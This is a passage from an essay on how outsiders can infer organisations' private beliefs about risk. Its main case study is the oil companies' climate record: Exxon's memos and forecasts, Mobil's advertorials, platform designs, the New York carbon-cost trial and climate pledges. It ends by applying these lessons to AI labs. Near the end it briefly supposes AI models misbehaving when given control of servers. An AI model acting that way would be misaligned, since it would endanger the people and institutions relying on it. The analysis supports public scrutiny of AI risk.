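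Britain has probably held back from regulating partly because most of the labs it would need to restrain are abroad. Britain pays for testing and publishes alarming results, so disbelief is an unlikely reason. It could still pass a law covering the British market, and its failure to do so suggests that ministers also care about investment. The European Union has passed such a law, and outsiders will learn more from how it uses its new powers. If the Commission fined an American lab over a safety failure despite American threats of tariffs in return, it would be risking economic harm to act on Europe's stated beliefs. The evidence suggests that China's government worries about AI in general and about political control in particular, but has not yet made preventing catastrophe a priority in its rules.

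Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If either proposes a limit that would bind his own country's labs, that will be the best evidence so far that he is worried and that rivalry has kept him from acting.

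## What the climate record shows about words, deeds and private knowledge

Nobody outside their governments can check such guesses about Trump or Xi against what the two men say in private. Outsiders can run a similar check on some oil companies, because journalists and lawsuits have uncovered what those companies wrote internally about climate change decades ago. An observer can infer what a company believed from its public words and conduct, then compare that inference with its memos.

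### Exxon's memos and Mobil's advertisements

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and, after their 1999 merger, ExxonMobil. Thirty-six were "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion columns, which ran in the New York Times between 1989 and 2004. One author judged whether each document accepted that global warming is real and caused by people. Both authors then separately judged a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on about nine in ten.

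| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Share of those that accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. Nine of those appeared in 1997, the year governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions. Twenty-four of the other documents, but none of the advertorials, mentioned that limits on emissions might leave some fossil fuels in the ground.

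The 80% figure for internal documents depends on an allowance for reasonable doubt. Supran and Oreskes excused documents up to 1990 for doubting that the world was warming, and documents up to 1995 for doubting that humans were the cause, because the United Nations' climate panel first reached those conclusions in 1990 and 1995. That seems fair, but the allowance covers nearly all the internal documents, since they date from before 1990. Without it, only 17% of those with a position simply accepted human-caused warming, and 61% mixed acceptance with doubt.

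An Exxon briefing from 1982 found no clear evidence that the earth was warming yet, but estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm it by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Exxon's scientists thought warming was probably coming but not yet detectable. The later advertorials mostly presented the doubt.

Most of the memos are older than the advertisements, but the companies are unlikely to have changed their minds in between, because the evidence for warming was getting stronger and company scientists kept publishing papers that accepted it. In 1995 Mobil also helped write an industry group's primer, which found that the contrarians had no convincing case against the standard account of warming.

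### How good the private forecasts were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, January 2023) tested the temperature projections in these documents. There were 16 projections, in 12 documents written between 1977 and 2003, and 12 of them came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics. The researchers digitised the graphs and compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases.

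Ten of the 16 projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Twelve did after correcting for the difference between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent studies. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change, the company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

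An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster believed it, since a forecast can come true even if the forecaster gave it a one in ten chance. The way Exxon handled the forecasts is better evidence of what it believed. The 1982 briefing, which contained one of the graphs, went to many of Exxon's managers and was marked for company use only. A manager presented the same graph at an internal conference in 1984.

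In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not yet understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". He may have distrusted his own scientists' models. The records show what the scientists thought and what they told managers, but are weaker evidence of what Raymond believed.

### ExxonMobil's replies

ExxonMobil spokesman Todd Spitler said that people who claim "Exxon Knew" are wrong, according to Michigan Public's *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt* (2023). He said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had recast honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. He also pointed to more than 150 papers from the company's research, 50 of them peer-reviewed (Fortune, 2023).

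Exxon's published papers are good evidence that it didn't hide its research, and Supran and Oreskes agree that it didn't. They object to what the company told people who don't read scientific journals. The median peer-reviewed paper in their collection had 21 citations, while an advertorial in the New York Times could reach millions of readers.

InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes a more specific criticism, made in 2020 by Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president. Before the merger, Mobil placed the advertorials, while the memos came mainly from Exxon, so a conflict between the two from that period does not show that one company contradicted itself. Swarup also complained that the campaign group Greenpeace had selected the advertorials.

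Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered Swarup's objection in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* with an analysis of 1,448 advertisements and a 1983 internal Mobil report. The report called the scientific uncertainty considerable, but said that doubled carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. This largely meets the objection, though there is still less evidence of what Mobil knew than of what Exxon knew.

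Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Swarup relied partly on a review that ExxonMobil had paid for, and didn't disclose the payment. A Rockefeller charity helped fund the 2017 study, and both of its authors have given expert advice in some lawsuits against oil companies.

### Platforms built for higher seas

A few weeks before the Kyoto talks, Mobil said in an advertisement that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". The year before, its engineers had allowed for a 0.5-metre rise in sea level over the 25-year life of a gas project off Nova Scotia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Oil braced for global warming while it fought regulations*. In 1989 Shell announced that it would build a $3 billion North Sea gas platform a metre or two higher than planned because of global warming. Both companies supported the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against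 limits on emissions.

William O'Keefe, a former chair of the coalition, sees no inconsistency, because companies always consider a range of outcomes before they spend billions. Arithmetic partly supports his view. Suppose raising a deck costs $20 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if the sea rose (both figures are invented). The work is worth paying for if the chance of such a rise is above 4%, so an engineer who thought the rise unlikely might still raise the deck.

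Mobil's allowance for half a metre of sea-level rise also looks more like a safety margin than a forecast. In 1995 the United Nations' climate panel expected a rise of about half a metre by 2100, and Mobil allowed for that much in 25 years. Regulators had some influence too. The consultant who wrote Mobil's assessment prepared it for the Canadian government, and a Dutch engineer said the designers of a North Sea pipeline had included climate protections partly to win German approval.

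The designs therefore show that the companies thought rising seas were possible, but not that managers thought a large rise was likely. They are even weaker evidence of whether the companies would pay to prevent one. Suppose the company could instead spend its $20 million on emissions cuts that would prevent $200 million of damage worldwide, only $1 million of it to the company. It would raise the deck rather than cut emissions, even if it were certain that the sea would rise.

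An organization can therefore reveal that it believes in a hazard by protecting its own property, even if it is unwilling to prevent the hazard. The industry was free-riding when it resisted Kyoto, and it would have been a mistake to treat that resistance as proof that it doubted the science.

Between 1986 and 1992, a research team at an Exxon affiliate studied the effects of warming in the Arctic. Its leader told an audience that warming "can only help lower exploration and development costs" in the Beaufort Sea, though he added that higher seas and bigger waves could damage coastal facilities (Los Angeles Times, 2015). But in 1990, Exxon's board had told shareholders that the facts and future effects were "very unclear" (Los Angeles Times, *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic*, 2015).

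The companies also paid to spread doubt. Between 1998 and 2005 ExxonMobil's foundation gave more than $15 million to organisations that questioned climate science. The spending is poor evidence that ExxonMobil itself doubted the science, since a company that accepted it and feared regulation would have had as much reason to pay.

### Carbon costs and the New York case

Many companies assume a future cost for each ton of carbon dioxide when they plan investments. ExxonMobil told the public that it used a "proxy cost" of about $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040 for richer countries. In 2018 New York's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had misled investors by using lower figures to evaluate its own projects. A gap between published and secret planning figures would seem to be just what someone trying to infer private beliefs should look for.

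Justice Barry Ostrager rejected the claim in December 2019, after a 12-day trial. He explained in his ruling that the company used two figures for different purposes (filed in federal court by ExxonMobil's lawyer Justin Anderson, 2020). It used the proxy cost to forecast world demand for oil and gas, so that figure covered every policy governments might adopt. For each project, planners used a separate cost based on the rules they expected it to face. Alberta, for example, taxed only part of a project's emissions.

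Ostrager found that ExxonMobil's publications had distinguished the two costs. He also thought no reasonable investor would trade shares because of speculative costs twenty or more years away. The state called no investor who claimed the company's disclosures had misled them. When the state's expert put the higher figures into the company's models, the projects still had an average return of 12.7%. The state did not appeal.

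ExxonMobil has since quoted Judge Ostrager's praise of its staff in reply to the "Exxon Knew" campaign. But Ostrager wrote that this was "not a climate change case". It concerned what the company told investors about carbon costs between 2013 and 2016, not what its scientists knew in 1982.

Even if the state had won, the carbon costs would have revealed little about whether ExxonMobil feared warming, because they measure what it expected governments to do. A company would plan for $80 a ton if it expected laws that cost it that much, and for nothing if it expected no laws, however dangerous it thought warming was. Similarly, an AI lab that sets money aside for future safety rules may only be predicting what Congress will do.

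### A sea wall for a golf course

Donald Trump had repeatedly called global warming a hoax before his golf resort at Doonbeg, on Ireland's west coast, applied in May 2016 for permission to build a rock wall 2.8 kilometres long. Politico reported that the application warned of faster erosion if predictions about global warming proved correct.

The application is weaker evidence of Trump's private belief than it looks. Storms had already washed away part of the dunes, so an owner who expected no further warming might have wanted the wall too. Trump may never have read the document, and global warming was a useful argument to put to an Irish planning authority. Suppose there was a 60% chance that his company would file such an application if he privately accepted that the seas were rising, and a 40% chance if he didn't (both numbers are invented). An observer who had thought it 30% likely that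 he accepted this should then raise that estimate to 39%. The company withdrew the plan that December and proposed two smaller barriers, which Ireland's planning board refused in 2020.

### Pledges by oil companies and states

More recently, some oil companies have instead sounded more worried than they act. In *The Clean Energy Claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) studied the four companies from 2009 to 2020. They counted terms such as "climate" and "transition" in annual reports, rated the companies' strategies, and examined their production and investment. The companies, especially BP and Shell, came to mention climate change more often. Their strategies changed too, but consisted more of pledges than actions, and their spending on clean energy was still insignificant and hard to trace.

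Li and colleagues conclude that accusations of greenwashing appear well founded. That seems right about the companies' claims to be changing, but it doesn't show that their leaders doubted climate science. They could have accepted all of it and still expected drilling to be the profitable choice because the world would keep buying oil.

*Credibility Gap in Net-Zero Climate Targets Leaves World at High Risk* (Rogelj et al., 2023) rated 35 government promises to cut net emissions to zero, based on whether the target had legal force, whether the government had a credible plan, and whether its existing policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. About 90% of the targets received low or very low confidence ratings. The central estimate of warming by 2100 was 2.6°C if governments did no more than their current policies required, and 1.7°C if they all kept their promises. How much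 warming a forecaster expects therefore depends heavily on how far they trust the promises.

These questions are about whether a government will act, and its sincerity matters only indirectly. They would apply just as well to AI companies' promises, such as the Seoul commitments.

*Determining the Credibility of Commitments in International Climate Policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022) asked 829 experts, many of them experienced in climate diplomacy, how credible they found different countries' pledges. The experts tied credibility closely to the quality of a country's political institutions. They also tended to find more ambitious pledges more credible, notably Europe's. This may be because governments that can keep ambitious pledges are more willing to make them, even if such pledges are harder to keep. The survey measured what experts believe about governments, and those beliefs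 can be wrong, as British ministers' beliefs about Hitler were.

### What prices reveal

Traders who bet on the weather don't need to persuade anyone. In *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate*, Schlenker and Taylor (2021) studied futures contracts that pay according to how hot or cold a city is over a set period. Summer contracts count the degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F, so a 75°F day adds 10 units. Schlenker and Taylor compared prices for eight American cities from 2001 to 2020 with climate models and weather records. The prices implied a warming trend similar to the one in the models, and they matched the models' pattern across cities and months more closely than the pattern in recent weather.

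The contracts avoid the main difficulty in inferring beliefs from bets, because a dollar is worth about the same to a trader after a hot August as after a cool one. Traders also learn within months whether they were right. But a trader could bet on warming without caring what caused it or wanting anyone to stop it.

House prices are harder to interpret. Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2019), in *Disaster on the Horizon*, found that American homes exposed to rising seas sold for about 7% less than similar homes at the same distance from the beach. Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, compared places where land is sinking with places where it is rising, and found little effect on prices. Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020) offer a partial explanation in *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?* They found that threatened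 homes sold for less in areas where more people believed in climate change. If so, local prices mostly reflect what residents believe about climate change rather than the risk itself.

### Which evidence would have exposed the belief

Suppose an observer in 1997 thought there was a 50% chance that an oil company's managers privately expected serious warming, and then saw the three pieces of evidence below, one after another. This example uses invented probabilities and assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others.

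| Evidence | Probability if managers expected warming | Probability if they didn't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements that stress doubt | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| A platform designed for higher seas | 0.8 | 0.5 | 52% |
| A memo in which managers accept their scientists' forecast | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% |

The advertisements suggest the wrong conclusion, but they are only weak evidence if the observer remembers that an advertiser who believed in the risk might run them too. The platform is about equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. Only the memo is strong evidence, and outsiders didn't have it.

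They did have some of the next best evidence. Exxon's scientists published papers, and engineers filed their designs with regulators. Both groups wrote for people who would notice a mistake, such as scientific reviewers or the builders of a platform. Under the earlier tests for a signal, such documents deserve more weight than an advertisement, even when they are public.

### Where AI differs

The oil companies played down a risk that their own scientists accepted, whereas several AI leaders warn of a risk and keep building towards it. A leak from an AI lab would therefore have to be interpreted differently. If the public warnings are hype, private messages should sound calmer than public ones. The little evidence that has emerged suggests the opposite. Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was less reassuring than its public statement, and the employees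 who spoke anonymously in November 2026 sounded more alarmed than their companies did.

Building sea walls is one of the more useful signals of private belief in the climate case, but AI has no equivalent for its worst outcome because no such protection exists against extinction. Bunkers and private stockpiles are a poor substitute, as the preparations of some AI staff showed. A lab can protect itself against smaller disasters, though, and outsiders could compare how it treats a new model internally with what it tells customers. If a lab refused to let the model manage the lab's servers but sold it to hospitals to manage theirs, that would be good evidence that the lab privately expected misbehaviour, though it would not show that the lab expected human extinction.

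Outsiders also had to wait a long time for the oil companies' records. Journalists published Exxon's 1982 briefing 33 years later, in 2015. Musk's lawsuit made Altman's 2015 email public after about nine years. If Amodei is right that a dangerous system could be months away, even nine years is too long to wait, and outsiders will need inspectors or employees to tell them much sooner what labs privately believe.
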